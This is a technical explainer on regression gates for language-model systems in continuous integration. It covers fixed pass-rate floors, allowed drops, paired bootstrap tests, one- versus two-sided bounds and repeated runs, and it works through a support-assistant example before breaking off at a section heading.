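# Build gates for AI systems: pass-rate thresholds, hard safety rules and statistical noise

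## How a build gate works and why its result varies

A build gate is an automatic check that a proposed change to a software system must pass before it joins the version in use. Software teams have run such gates for more than two decades. Teams that build products on large language models now also run them on changes to the prompt (the written instructions that steer the model), to the model, or to an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). The gate runs the changed system on a fixed set of test inputs, counts how many answers pass, and blocks the change if too few do. But the same system can score differently on two runs, and it would score differently again on another, equally sensible set of inputs. A gate can therefore block a harmless change or let a real loss of quality through, and the decision rules that people use or propose differ largely in which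 of those mistakes they guard against.

A case is one test input with a rule for deciding whether the system's answer passes. A suite is the set of cases that a gate runs, and the pass rate is the share of case runs that pass. The baseline is the version in use, and the candidate is the changed version that would replace it. A regression gate is a build gate that blocks a candidate whose pass rate is too low, either in absolute terms or relative to the baseline.

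### Continuous integration, and what a language model changes

Build gates are part of a practice called continuous integration. Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) defines it as a practice in which every team member merges changes into a shared codebase at least daily, and an automated build, including tests, verifies each merge. In his example, a programmer adding a small feature copies the current shared code (the mainline), edits it and adds tests. Before pushing the change, the programmer fetches whatever colleagues have merged in the meantime and runs the tests again. One test fails because a colleague has moved some logic out of a function, and the new code still calls the function the old way. The programmer fixes the call and pushes the change. A separate service then rebuilds everything on its own machine, in case the tests passed only because of something specific to the programmer's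 computer. The cause of the failure is easy to find because only a few hours of work separate the last good version from the broken one. Some teams hold each change on a side branch until the build succeeds, which makes the build a gate in the strict sense.

In conventional software, any failing test fails the whole build; in Fowler's words, "99.9% green is still red". The rule works because a conventional program gives the same output for the same input, so a failure nearly always points to a fault. The exceptions are flaky tests, which both pass and fail on identical code. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) cites a figure from Google that flaky failures cause 3.5% of the runs in its testing infrastructure to fail. In *Continuous Integration*, a chapter on Google's practice, Tannenbaum advises teams to keep flaky tests out of the checks that can block people from submitting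 work, since many engineers would otherwise end up debugging the same failure, which had nothing to do with their changes.

Developers can fix a flaky test, but with a language model the variation is in the system being tested, and no fix to the test removes it. Even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, answers may differ slightly between calls. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) attributes this to hardware arithmetic, the software's implementation of sampling, and the batching of requests. Suppose that a system has a 99% chance of passing each of 200 cases, independently. All 200 pass in only about 13% of runs, so a gate with Fowler's rule would fail about 87% of the time even if nothing had changed. *CASPER* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Ma and colleagues, says that one failed case signals a regression in traditional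 software, but that a group of related cases is a better unit for systems built on language models.

Conventional tools can choose which tests to run by working out which ones a code change might affect. They can't do this for an edit to an agent, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out in a study of one organisation's agent. A single new line in a prompt can change the answer to any case in the suite.

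### One change, from trigger to merge

Suppose a developer rewrites a paragraph of a customer-support assistant's prompt and opens a pull request, which is a proposed merge on a code-hosting service such as GitHub. Red Hat's *Add automated AI evaluations to your CI/CD pipeline* (2026) gives a complete working gate for this situation. The gate starts whenever a pull request changes the model folder, the prompts folder or the evaluation's configuration file. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes additional triggers for changes to the ranking of retrieved documents and major updates to the documents themselves. Neither set of triggers covers an outside provider updating a model under the same name, because no file changes on the team's side. This is one reason to run the evaluation suite on a schedule as well.

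The gate then sends the input of every case to the candidate and collects the answers. Red Hat's example times out if this takes more than an hour. Graders then mark the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people. Code can check for an exact string or run a program's tests, which is quick, cheap and repeatable, but it fails good answers that take an unexpected form. A judge, which is a language model that decides whether an answer passes, can handle free text but costs more and is less consistent. Teams check judges against human graders, who are far too slow to use during a build. For agents, teams also have to choose what to grade. If a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, it is better for the grader to look for the reservation in the database than to rely on the agent's statement.

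After grading, the gate compares the candidate's results with a stored record of the baseline's. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes using a language model to filter out false alerts about leaked passwords and keys. The team recorded the prompt, model, test data version and system configuration for every run, and changed one major thing at a time. Otherwise, a team can credit a new prompt with an improvement that came from a new model. Even a carefully recorded baseline score comes from a particular run and partly reflects chance. Running the baseline again alongside the candidate costs twice as much but tests both versions under the same conditions.

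The program that runs the gate reports the result of the comparison through its exit code, a whole number that every program returns when it finishes. GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* defines zero as success and any other value as failure. In Red Hat's workflow, the exit code is 1 both when the evaluation service does not respond and when a suite's results fall short, so anyone who sees a failed check has to open the logs to learn which happened. The workflow exports the scores whether or not the gate succeeds.

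According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a failed check blocks a merge only if the team has made that check required, and a skipped check counts as satisfied. Administrators can bypass the restriction by default, and they have a motive to do so if the gate fails too often when nothing is wrong.

### Quick, nightly and release suites

Running every case on every change would be impractical for most teams. Fowler recommends a first build of about ten minutes, which takes shortcuts and misses some faults. A second stage follows, which may take a couple of hours and need not run after every change. When the second stage finds a fault, the team tries to add a quick test for it to the first. Tannenbaum reports that Google similarly runs fast, reliable tests before a change goes in, slower and less stable ones afterwards, and a comprehensive suite on each release candidate, the assembled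 version that the team may ship.

Applied to AI systems, this means running a quick suite on each change, a broader suite nightly, and the largest suite before customers get the new version. The quick suites tend to be small. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) describes purpose-built sets, often of a hundred or more examples, that cover core features, past bugs and known edge cases. It favors fixed checks over judges because the suite runs so often. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show up in a small sample, and expects mature agents to need more. The quick suite is therefore used for the most decisions, and because it is the smallest, its score varies the most by chance.

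### Answer noise, case-sampling noise and grader error

Answer noise is variation that arises because the same system answers the same case differently on different runs. Case-sampling noise arises because the suite contains one set of cases rather than another equally good set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, defines both and calls them prediction noise and data noise. If a team runs its suite ten times, the spread of the ten scores measures only answer noise, because every run uses the same cases.

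An example from Wang shows how the choice of questions adds noise that reruns don't reveal. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B answers 52. Suppose both are perfectly repeatable, so a rerun gives 50 and 52 again. B's lead is still not reliable. If A can answer half of all the questions the examiner might have picked, its score on a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

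The general formula is short. Write p for the pass rate and n for the number of cases. The standard error of the pass rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

"True" here means the rate over an unlimited supply of cases of the same kind. The formula assumes independent cases and one answer to each. At 92% on 200 cases it gives 1.9 percentage points; at 92% on 50 cases, 3.8 points. Wang works it out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 points. Because n stands under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many cases. A confidence interval is a range that, over repeated sampling, contains the true value at a stated rate such as 95%, and the usual approximation extends 1.96 standard errors to either side: roughly 88% to 96% for a score of 92%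 on 200 cases. (The bootstrap, which redraws the observed cases many times over, is another way to estimate the same uncertainty.)

This standard error covers both answer noise and case-sampling noise. At one extreme is a suite drawn from possible cases of which 92% always pass and the rest always fail. Every rerun gives the same score, so all the uncertainty comes from which cases the team happened to pick. At the other extreme, every case has a 92% chance of passing on each run, so scores vary between reruns and the choice of cases makes no difference. The standard error is 1.9 points in both. Real suites lie between the two, and a team deciding how to allocate its runs needs to know where its own suite falls, because running each case several times and averaging reduces answer noise, but only adding cases reduces case-sampling noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions,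 answer noise was usually larger, though all the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and case-sampling noise could be larger at a low temperature.

Grader error is a wrong verdict on an answer, and the formula does not account for all of it. Anthropic mentions a flaw found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task may require a script without specifying where to save it. The grader checks only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails. If such faults fail 5 correct answers in every 200 cases, the score is 2.5 points too low, however many cases the suite has. A judge may also add randomness by giving the same answer different verdicts at different times.

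### False alarms and missed drops

A false alarm occurs when the gate blocks a candidate that is no worse than the baseline. A missed drop occurs when the gate passes a candidate that is worse by more than the team tolerates. On a suite of fixed size, shifting the blocking threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

The formula's assumptions are good enough for an example. Suppose a gate runs 200 cases and blocks any candidate that scores below a threshold. One candidate has a true pass rate of 92%, the same as the baseline's. Another has a true pass rate of 88%, a drop the team considers unacceptable.

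| Gate blocks a score below | Harmless candidate blocked (false alarm) | Worse candidate passed (missed drop) |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | about 2% of runs | about 55% of runs |
| 90% | about 12% of runs | about 23% of runs |
| 92% | about 43% of runs | about 5% of runs |

The two candidates' scores overlap, so moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed drops, and vice versa. To reduce both, the team has to make the scores vary less by running more cases. With 800 cases and a 90% threshold, false alarms fall to about 2% and missed drops to about 4%, but the gate costs four times as much to run.

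Retries also make one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Tannenbaum lists repeated attempts as a common tactic against unstable tests. Suppose an assistant gets a case right three times in four. If the gate requires only one success in three attempts, the case passes about 98% of the time; if it requires three, the case passes about 42% of the time, a figure that Anthropic also gives. Requiring one success reduces failed builds but hides a weakness that affects one customer in four, while requiring three exposes the weakness but fails the build most of the time.

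Missed drops in quality are harder to notice than false alarms, which keep a developer waiting, and they surface later, if at all. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make the agent less wordy. In combination with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it on April 20. It was one of three changes in March and April that together looked like a broad decline, and at first neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, puts the loss from prompt changes at 3% and describes the suite as too narrow to detect it. A suite with no cases of the affected kind would have missed the loss however many cases it had. A broad suite could still have been too small, and one with 200 cases might have missed the loss because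 3 points is less than twice the standard error of a single score.

Published measurements of how often gates miss regressions or raise false alarms are harder to find than measurements of how well a suite ranks systems. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* tested how closely a partial run reproduces the full pass rate and ranking, but it leaves to future work the measurement of both errors at the thresholds teams use in practice.

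### A support assistant with 200 ordinary cases and 40 safety cases

In the running example, the support assistant's suite has 200 ordinary cases. The gate has run each case once on the baseline and once on the candidate with the rewritten prompt.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 170 | 14 | 184 |
| Baseline fails | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

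The baseline passes 184 of 200 cases, or 92%, and the candidate passes 176, or 88%. Taken separately, the scores have standard errors of 1.9 and 2.3 percentage points. The candidate fails 14 cases that the baseline passes and passes 6 that the baseline fails, so the measured drop is 8 cases, or 4 points. The other 180 cases have the same result under both versions. Comparing two versions case by case is called a paired comparison. It requires the individual results of both versions on the same suite, so a team that has stored only the 92% score cannot make one.

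Another 40 cases are safety-labelled, meaning the team decided in advance that failing any of them is unacceptable, whatever the overall pass rate. One such failure would be giving a customer's address to another customer. The candidate fails one of the 40.

The rules below are different ways to decide whether the gate should let a candidate through. Before the run, the team may have set a margin, the largest true drop it is willing to accept. The first rule comes from *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026). *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out the second, third and fourth side by side. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) contains a version of the last, in which a fixed list of critical failures overrides every other setting.

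- A fixed bar blocks the candidate if its pass rate falls below a number that the team chose in advance.
- A fixed allowed drop blocks the candidate if its measured pass rate lies further below the baseline's than a set number of points.
- A detected-drop rule blocks the candidate only if the confidence interval for the change lies wholly below the tolerated level.
- A non-inferiority rule passes the candidate only if the confidence interval for the change lies wholly above minus the margin.
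- A hard safety gate blocks the candidate on any failure of a safety-labelled case, whatever the other 239 results.

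## Fixed bars and fixed allowed drops

The two simplest rules, a fixed bar (or floor) and a fixed allowed drop (or allowance), can give opposite results for the same run. The support assistant's candidate scored 88% against a baseline of 92%. A 90% floor blocks it, but a 5-point allowance passes it because its score dropped only 4 points.

The two rules can give different results because a fixed bar doesn't depend on the baseline's score and a fixed allowed drop sets no minimum score. A 90% bar passes a candidate at 91% even if the version in use scores 98%, but it blocks an improvement from 89% to 89.5%. An allowed drop of two points lets a candidate at 58% replace a baseline at 60%.

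### The case for a fixed number

With a fixed floor on the pass rate, anyone who can read a percentage can check the gate's decision. Whoever owns the product should decide how many wrong answers customers should put up with, and can set the floor without knowing what a standard error is. A floor also needs only the candidate's score, so the gate does not have to run the baseline.

In *Understanding evaluation collections in EvalHub*, Red Hat (2026) argues that keeping thresholds in a versioned file makes a team more disciplined. Otherwise, a team's release criteria may exist only in a chat thread or in someone's head. With the file, the team settles its thresholds before the results arrive, and nobody can relax them the night before a launch without deliberately editing it.

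Fixed bars work best for catching outright breakage. Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, a post on a personal software blog, describes a 30-case suite that runs in three to five minutes on every pull request. It can catch a prompt template that no longer renders, or a filter that has started blocking every legitimate question. Faults like these ruin a large share of the answers, so a crude rule is enough to catch them. If the floor were 80%, an assistant with a true pass rate of 92% would fall below it in fewer than 1% of runs, and one that had collapsed to 50% would pass in fewer than one run in a thousand. The same gate would catch a fall from 92% to 88% only about 6% of the time, because 30 cases are too few to detect such a small drop reliably.

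### How evaluation tools implement the two rules

Promptfoo is a tool that tests prompts and models. According to its *Command line* manual, a team can set a minimum pass rate, and the program returns exit code 100 when the score is lower. The default minimum is 100%, so every test must pass, as in conventional software testing. A team with a large suite will usually have to lower it to make the gate usable. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives a short script that calculates the pass rate from the results file and fails the build if the rate is below 95%.

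In Langfuse's *LLM regression testing*, one script requires a support agent to average at least 0.9 on a code check that the answer contains the expected text, and at least 0.8 on a judge's verdicts about whether the answer is faithful to a reference. If either average is too low, the script raises an error and the build fails. Langfuse advises teams to report a new judge score only as a warning until its baseline has held steady and the false alarms have stopped, and then to let it block merges.

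EvalHub, an evaluation service, applies a minimum score to each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and another to the weighted average of all of them, according to Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*. In an example from Red Hat, six benchmarks have minimums between 25 and 65, and the weighted average must reach 55. The average alone decides the exit code, so a model could miss two of the minimums and still pass if its other scores were high enough. A model that only just met all six would average about 49 and fail. If a project refers to a shared set of thresholds by name, as Red Hat recommends, editing that set changes the project's gate even if the project's own files stay the same. The edit is still deliberate, but the developer whose build it blocks may not know about it.

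Tools from conventional machine learning also compare the candidate with the baseline. An example in the documentation for TensorFlow's Model Analysis library combines a floor of 0.7 on a classifier's ranking accuracy with an allowed drop of 0.0000000001, which is only enough to absorb rounding. That is reasonable for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same data, because an unchanged version will show no drop. With a language model, the same setting would produce frequent false alarms.

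MLflow, another machine-learning toolkit, accepts only a positive number as its minimum absolute change, so the candidate has to beat the baseline. That suits a team deciding whether to adopt a newly trained model, but most harmless prompt edits would fail. A smaller tool for language models, listed on PyPI, the Python package index, has a setting for the allowed drop, called "max_regression", alongside an absolute floor.

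### Four weeks with a promote, hold or rollback gate

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* studies a set of fixed bars over four weeks of work on a marketing-analytics assistant made of eight cooperating agents. The assistant had no outside customers yet. Every merge to the main branch started a test run, and the study covers 38 runs across more than 20 internal releases.

| Measure | Required to promote | Worst result in 38 runs |
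|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | 91.5% |
| Context kept across turns | at least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety cases passed | at least 95% | 96% |
| Answers citing evidence where needed | at least 80% | 50% |

The gate promoted builds that met all five bars, rolled back those with any score below 70% of its bar, and held the rest for engineers to examine. It promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. The rollbacks were the first two runs. In both, only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any, which was below the rollback threshold of 56%. Task success was 100% in both runs, so a gate that checked only task success would have promoted them.

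The task-success floor never came close to blocking a build. The team had set it at 80%, 12 to 15 points below the usual rate of 92% to 95%. This makes false alarms very rare but can let large drops through. Several runs had 106 cases, and with that many, a build with a true success rate of 85% would clear the floor more than nine times in ten.

The study has no count of missed drops, because nobody established independently which of the 36 promoted builds were worse than their predecessors. Nor did anyone run the same releases without the gate or under a different rule. The study does report that without the evidence bar, one of several it tried removing, the gate would have promoted both "severe" failures, whereas the full gate promoted neither. But a build counts as severe because the full gate rejected it, so the full gate could not have done badly in this comparison. The finding that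 no promoted build led to a later rollback has the same weakness, because it compares the gate's verdicts with other verdicts from the same gate. The suite also grew from 59 to 133 cases, so a decline in task success over the period may only mean that the cases became harder.

The study is better evidence that such a gate is practical. The median run took about seven minutes, and each additional case added about six seconds. Maiorano, the author, claims that this gate was effective, but not that it outperforms other designs.

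### What a fixed allowance costs in false alarms

Suppose a gate runs the same version of the support assistant twice on its 200 ordinary cases, and 10% of the cases, or 20, change verdict. Nothing about the system has changed, so each of these cases is as likely to have gone from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The result is like tossing 20 coins and subtracting tails from heads. The typical size of the difference is √20, or about 4.5 cases, which is 2.2 points on a suite of 200. More generally, if a share d of n cases change verdict between runs of an unchanged system, the standard error of the difference in pass rate is

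√( d / n ).

A rule that blocks any drop of more than 2 points takes effect at a loss of five cases. Chance alone produces a loss that large in about 16% of comparisons where the build is unchanged, so a team that merged ten harmless changes would expect one or two to be blocked.

The table shows the false-alarm rate for several allowances and how often each would miss the drop if the candidate were truly 4 points worse. The calculation treats cases as independent and assumes that 10% of them still change verdict when the candidate is worse.

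| Allowed drop | Gate blocks an unchanged build | Gate passes a build that is 4 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | about 46% | about 4% |
| 2 points | about 16% | about 22% |
| 3 points | about 7% | about 37% |
| 4 points | about 3% | about 55% |
| 5 points | about 1% | about 72% |

In the running example, 20 verdicts changed between the baseline and the candidate, exactly as many as this amount of noise produces when the system itself has not changed. Only the uneven split, 14 losses to 6 gains, suggests a real decline. A rule that uses only the two pass rates cannot account for how many verdicts changed.

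These figures assume that the gate reruns the baseline for every comparison. If it uses a stored score instead, one lucky or unlucky run affects every later decision until someone replaces that score. A single score varies by about 1.6 points under the same assumptions. If the stored baseline were 1.5 points too high, a gate with a 2-point allowance would block about one unchanged build in three. If it were 1.5 points too low, the gate would block only about one in a hundred, and real losses would get through more easily.

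### Setting the allowance outside the noise

Defenders of fixed numbers can fairly reply that 2 points was the wrong number. Barking Iguana recommends running an unchanged system five times before choosing any threshold, then basing the allowed drop on the spread of the scores. Langfuse suggests something similar for minimum scores, such as a threshold of 0.8 for a baseline of 0.88, and warns that with fewer than about 20 cases, a single unreliable answer can move the average by 5 points or more. The rule stays as readable as before, because the team does a little statistics once and everyone then uses a plain number.

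The team has to base the allowed drop on the spread of the difference between two runs. That spread is √2 times the spread of a single score (here 2.2 points against 1.6), so an allowance based on single scores will be too tight.

Widening the allowance from 2 points to 5 reduces false alarms from about one unchanged build in six to one in a hundred, but the gate then passes a candidate that is 4 points worse about 72% of the time. An allowance based on noise doesn't take into account how much quality loss is acceptable. If the product owner will accept a loss of 2 points but noise makes a 5-point allowance necessary, no single allowance can meet both requirements. Adding cases would help. With 800 cases and the same share of changing verdicts, a 2-point allowance blocks about 3% of unchanged builds and passes a 4-point loss about 4% of the time.

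Repeating only the doubtful runs also improves the gate and takes less computation. Under Barking Iguana's rule, a candidate that scores level or better passes, one that falls by more than the allowance fails, and one in between runs again. If the second result is also within the allowance, the candidate passes and the release record notes a near miss; otherwise it fails. Barking Iguana tells teams to write this rule down beforehand, since otherwise people will decide it with a release waiting. With a 4-point allowance on the 200-case suite, and if the gate reruns both versions each time, the chance of missing a 4-point drop falls from about 55% to about 32%, while the false alarm rate rises only from about 3% to 4%. A little over 40% of unchanged builds need a second run.

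### Baseline creep

An allowance applies to one change at a time, and each accepted candidate becomes the next baseline, so small drops can add up. Suppose ten successive prompt edits each lower the support assistant's true pass rate by 1 point. With a 5-point allowance and fresh runs of both versions, each edit has about a 97% chance of passing. All ten pass about three times in four, which takes the assistant from 92% to 82%. A 2-point allowance would block about 29% of such edits at the first attempt, but a developer who suspects noise and reruns the gate will often get the edit through.

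Adding a floor to the allowed drop limits the total loss. The TensorFlow example combines the two, and a floor of 88% would catch this slide long before it reached 82%. But floors can become outdated. Barking Iguana argues that an old floor either sits so far below current performance that it never blocks anything, or has been lowered every time it blocked something. Confident AI, which sells evaluation tools, advises setting thresholds at or slightly below the current version's measured score and tightening them as quality improves. That keeps the floor up to date but brings back the false alarms. With the noise assumed here, a floor at the assistant's true 92% blocks an unchanged build about 44% of the time, and a floor at 91% does so about one time in five.

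A team can also look for creep outside the gate. The 400-case suite in Barking Iguana's design runs every night without blocking anything, and the team keeps the scores. On the assistant's 200 cases, the average of seven nightly runs varies by only about 0.6 points, so a 2-point loss is easier to detect between weekly averages than between two single runs. The gate could also compare each candidate with an older release as well as the latest one, to detect small losses that add up over several releases.

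## Blocking only when a drop is statistically detected

A fixed allowance works only if someone measures the noise, picks a number and revises it whenever the suite changes. A detected-drop rule recalculates the allowance from every run. It blocks a candidate only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies below zero, or below minus the margin if the team tolerates some loss. Every other candidate passes, including one whose measured loss could easily be due to chance.

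### Why false alarms do lasting damage

The main argument for the rule is that developers start to ignore a gate that often blocks harmless changes, including when it blocks harmful ones. Most of the evidence comes from flaky tests in conventional software. One developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) said that people start ignoring such tests "and then they will introduce real bugs in the product". The interviews also include a case in which memory faults caused intermittent test failures that showed up on customers' premises. The 335 professional developers in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) rated lost trust and wasted working time as the worst effects, ahead of the computing used for reruns. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 73% of respondents said that a test is no longer fully reliable once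 it becomes flaky.

These are opinions, and none of the three studies counts the real faults that got through because somebody ignored a warning. The studies are still relevant to AI systems, because a developer who reruns a failed gate and sees it pass has the same experience as a developer with a flaky test.

The share of blocks that are false alarms depends on how rare bad changes are. Suppose that 5 of every 100 changes make the support assistant 4 points worse and the other 95 do no harm. A 2-point allowance on 200 cases blocks about 15 of the harmless changes and 4 of the bad ones, so roughly four blocks in five are false alarms. A detected-drop rule set to block 5% of harmless changes blocks about 5 of those and 3 of the bad ones. About 3 of 8 blocks are then correct, compared with 4 of 19 under the allowance, but one more bad change gets through.

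Microsoft's GitHub action for testing agents reports confidence intervals and a significance test, so that teams can tell real changes from random variation. Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, recommends running regression tests on about 1,000 inputs that never change, so that "if your score drops, you're certain that your code is broken". That certainty is unwarranted, because answer noise alone can make an unchanged system score lower on nearly half of its reruns. The guide recommends a bootstrap interval only for the final check of a release candidate, which uses 1,000 inputs newly drawn from a large pool.

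### The paired bootstrap, step by step

For each case in the suite, which both versions run, the gate subtracts the baseline's result from the candidate's, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The difference is −1 if only the baseline passed, +1 if only the candidate passed, and 0 if both had the same result. In the running example, 14 cases score −1, 6 score +1 and 180 score 0, so the average is −0.04, or −4 percentage points.

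The gate then simulates having picked a different suite. It draws 200 cases at random from the 200 it has, putting each one back after drawing it, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. One redraw might contain 17 losses and 5 gains, and the next 11 losses and 8 gains. The gate does this 10,000 times and averages the differences in each redraw. The 95th percentile of those averages is the upper bound for the change.

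```
for each case i:
    b = mean of the baseline's results on case i     (pass = 1, fail = 0)
    c = mean of the candidate's results on case i
    diff[i] = c - b

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n cases from the n cases, with replacement
    save the mean of their diffs

upper = 95th percentile of the saved means
block if upper < -margin        (margin = 0 if no drop is tolerated)
```

For an ordinary pass rate, a formula gives nearly the same answer without any redrawing. Write l for the share of cases lost and g for the share gained. The standard error of the change is

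√( (l + g − (l − g)²) / n ).

With l = 0.07, g = 0.03 and n = 200, this is 2.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions. It is more useful when a team gates on a statistic whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median. Both methods assume that the cases are independent and reasonably numerous.

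Without pairing, the gate would combine the two versions' separate standard errors, 1.9 and 2.3 points, into √(1.9² + 2.3²), or 3.0 points. Pairing gives a smaller figure because the two versions tend to fail the same cases. If their failures were unrelated, the two versions, with pass rates of 92% and 88%, would have differed on about 36 verdicts, but they differed on only 20.

Pairing also separates situations that look identical in the totals. In each row below, the baseline passes 184 cases and the candidate passes 176.

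| Cases lost | Cases gained | Standard error | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) | Decision, no drop tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.4 points | −1.7 points | block |
| 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | −0.35 points | block |
| 20 | 12 | 2.8 points | +0.6 points | pass |

The detected-drop rule blocks the candidate that lost 8 cases and gained none, but passes the one that also had a net loss of 8 because so many of its verdicts changed in both directions that the loss could plausibly be noise.

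*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of per-case scores and returns the difference, a bootstrap interval and a significance test in one call, so teams need not write the code themselves. Its methods are all decades old. Chandrahas argues that people leave out error bars largely because they have had to program the tests by hand.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

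The result in the middle row of the table depends on whether the gate uses a two-sided interval or a one-sided bound, a choice unrelated to the assistant. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. For the running example, it extends from about −8.3 to +0.3 points, which includes zero, so the gate passes the candidate. A one-sided 95% bound leaves out the whole 5% at the upper end. This puts the upper bound at about −0.35 points, which is below zero, so the gate blocks the candidate.

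(Redrawing whole cases gives slightly coarser numbers, since one case is half a point. The 95th percentile of the redrawn averages is −0.5.)

A gate only needs to detect losses, which is an argument for the one-sided bound. That bound blocks 5% of harmless changes, while the two-sided interval blocks 2.5%. Either can be reasonable, but the team has to choose before it sees results. Otherwise, when the two methods disagree, a developer with a deadline and a cautious reviewer can each cite a correct calculation that supports the decision they want.

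When a result is this close to the threshold, the choice of test can change the decision. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the formula above and the sign test agree when many verdicts have changed. The sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give at least as many losses as were observed. For 14 losses out of 20, the exact probability is 5.8%, so the sign test would not block the build under a 5% rule, although the bootstrap and the formula would. Chandrahas uses the exact calculation in one of the library's tests when fewer than 25 verdicts differ. A gate's configuration file should therefore name the test as well as the error rate.

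### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

A common shortcut is to compute a separate interval for each score and block only if the intervals don't overlap. In the example, the baseline's 95% interval runs from about 88.2% to 95.8% and the candidate's from about 83.5% to 92.5%. These overlap widely, so a gate using the shortcut passes the candidate.

The shortcut adds the two margins of error, as if the baseline had scored as far above its true pass rate as it plausibly could and the candidate as far below. That combination is much rarer than either event alone. Miller gives the correct calculation for two independent scores, which squares the standard errors, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. With scores like these, the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 8.3 points. A proper unpaired comparison at the two-sided 95% level needs a gap of 5.9 points,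 and a paired one needs 4.3.

The shortcut also ignores which cases changed. For the candidate that lost 8 cases and gained none, the separate intervals are the same as before and still overlap, even though eight losses and no gains would happen by chance only once in 256 times.

### Running each case several times

When answers vary a lot between runs, a team can compare versions more precisely with the same cases by running each case several times. The bootstrap stays almost the same, except that the gate resamples cases using each case's difference in pass rate. If the baseline passes a case in five out of five runs and the candidate passes it in three out of five, the difference for that case is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4.

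The gate must not count repeated answers as additional cases because, as Miller points out, several answers to one question are not independent draws. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same input, running 200 cases five times would add no information, but a gate that pooled the 1,000 results would calculate a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 2.2 and block builds far too easily.

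Miller's formula for the number of cases shows what repetition can and cannot do:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the drop the team wants to detect, and z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed drops. The term ω² is the variance across cases of the true difference between the versions. The two σ² terms are the answer noise of each version, and K is the number of times the gate runs each case. Raising K reduces the answer noise but does not change ω².

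In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The stated assumptions imply a slightly smaller ω² than the one Miller uses, and with that correction the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

Suppose a null run, which compares the support assistant's baseline with itself, shows that 6% of verdicts change through answer noise alone. Running every case four times on both versions would then cut the standard error of the change from 2.2 points to about 1.6. Running 370 cases once would be about as informative as running 200 cases four times, and would need 370 answers per version instead of 800. But somebody has to write and check each new case, while a repeat takes only computing time.

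Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier answers unless the product itself will run at that temperature. In an example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero removes the answer noise but triples the case-sampling variance. The total variance is then no lower than with one ordinary answer per question, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

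Wang used question-level results from many models on many benchmarks to measure how much pairing and averaging help in practice. The figures below are for a typical pair of models that solve about half of HumanEval.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
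| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the noise from some questions being harder than others for both systems. The remaining noise is mostly answer noise, and averaging removes much of that.

Wang's other example is closer to a regression gate because it compares two models trained from the same starting model by different methods. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The difference was not meaningful without pairing, but it was 1.7 standard errors with pairing and 3.5 after averaging over five successive saved versions of each model as well. Five repeats could have raised the figure from 1.7 to at most about 3.8, so nearly all of the noise was answer noise. Successive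 saved versions are not quite the same system, though, so the result may not carry over exactly to five runs of one prompt.

Teams that have not measured their own noise can use the standard error of a single score as a quick estimate. Wang found that it is usually close to the paired standard error of a difference when each question is answered once. For the assistant, at an average pass rate of 90%, the estimate is 2.1 points and the measured value is 2.2. Wang did not measure suites that rely on a judge's opinion of tone or helpfulness, so the estimate may not hold for them.

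A statistically significant drop can be too small to matter. Wang describes one model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 61% of the time. With enough answers, the difference becomes significant, although few users would notice it. The team therefore has to decide separately how large a drop is worth blocking.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

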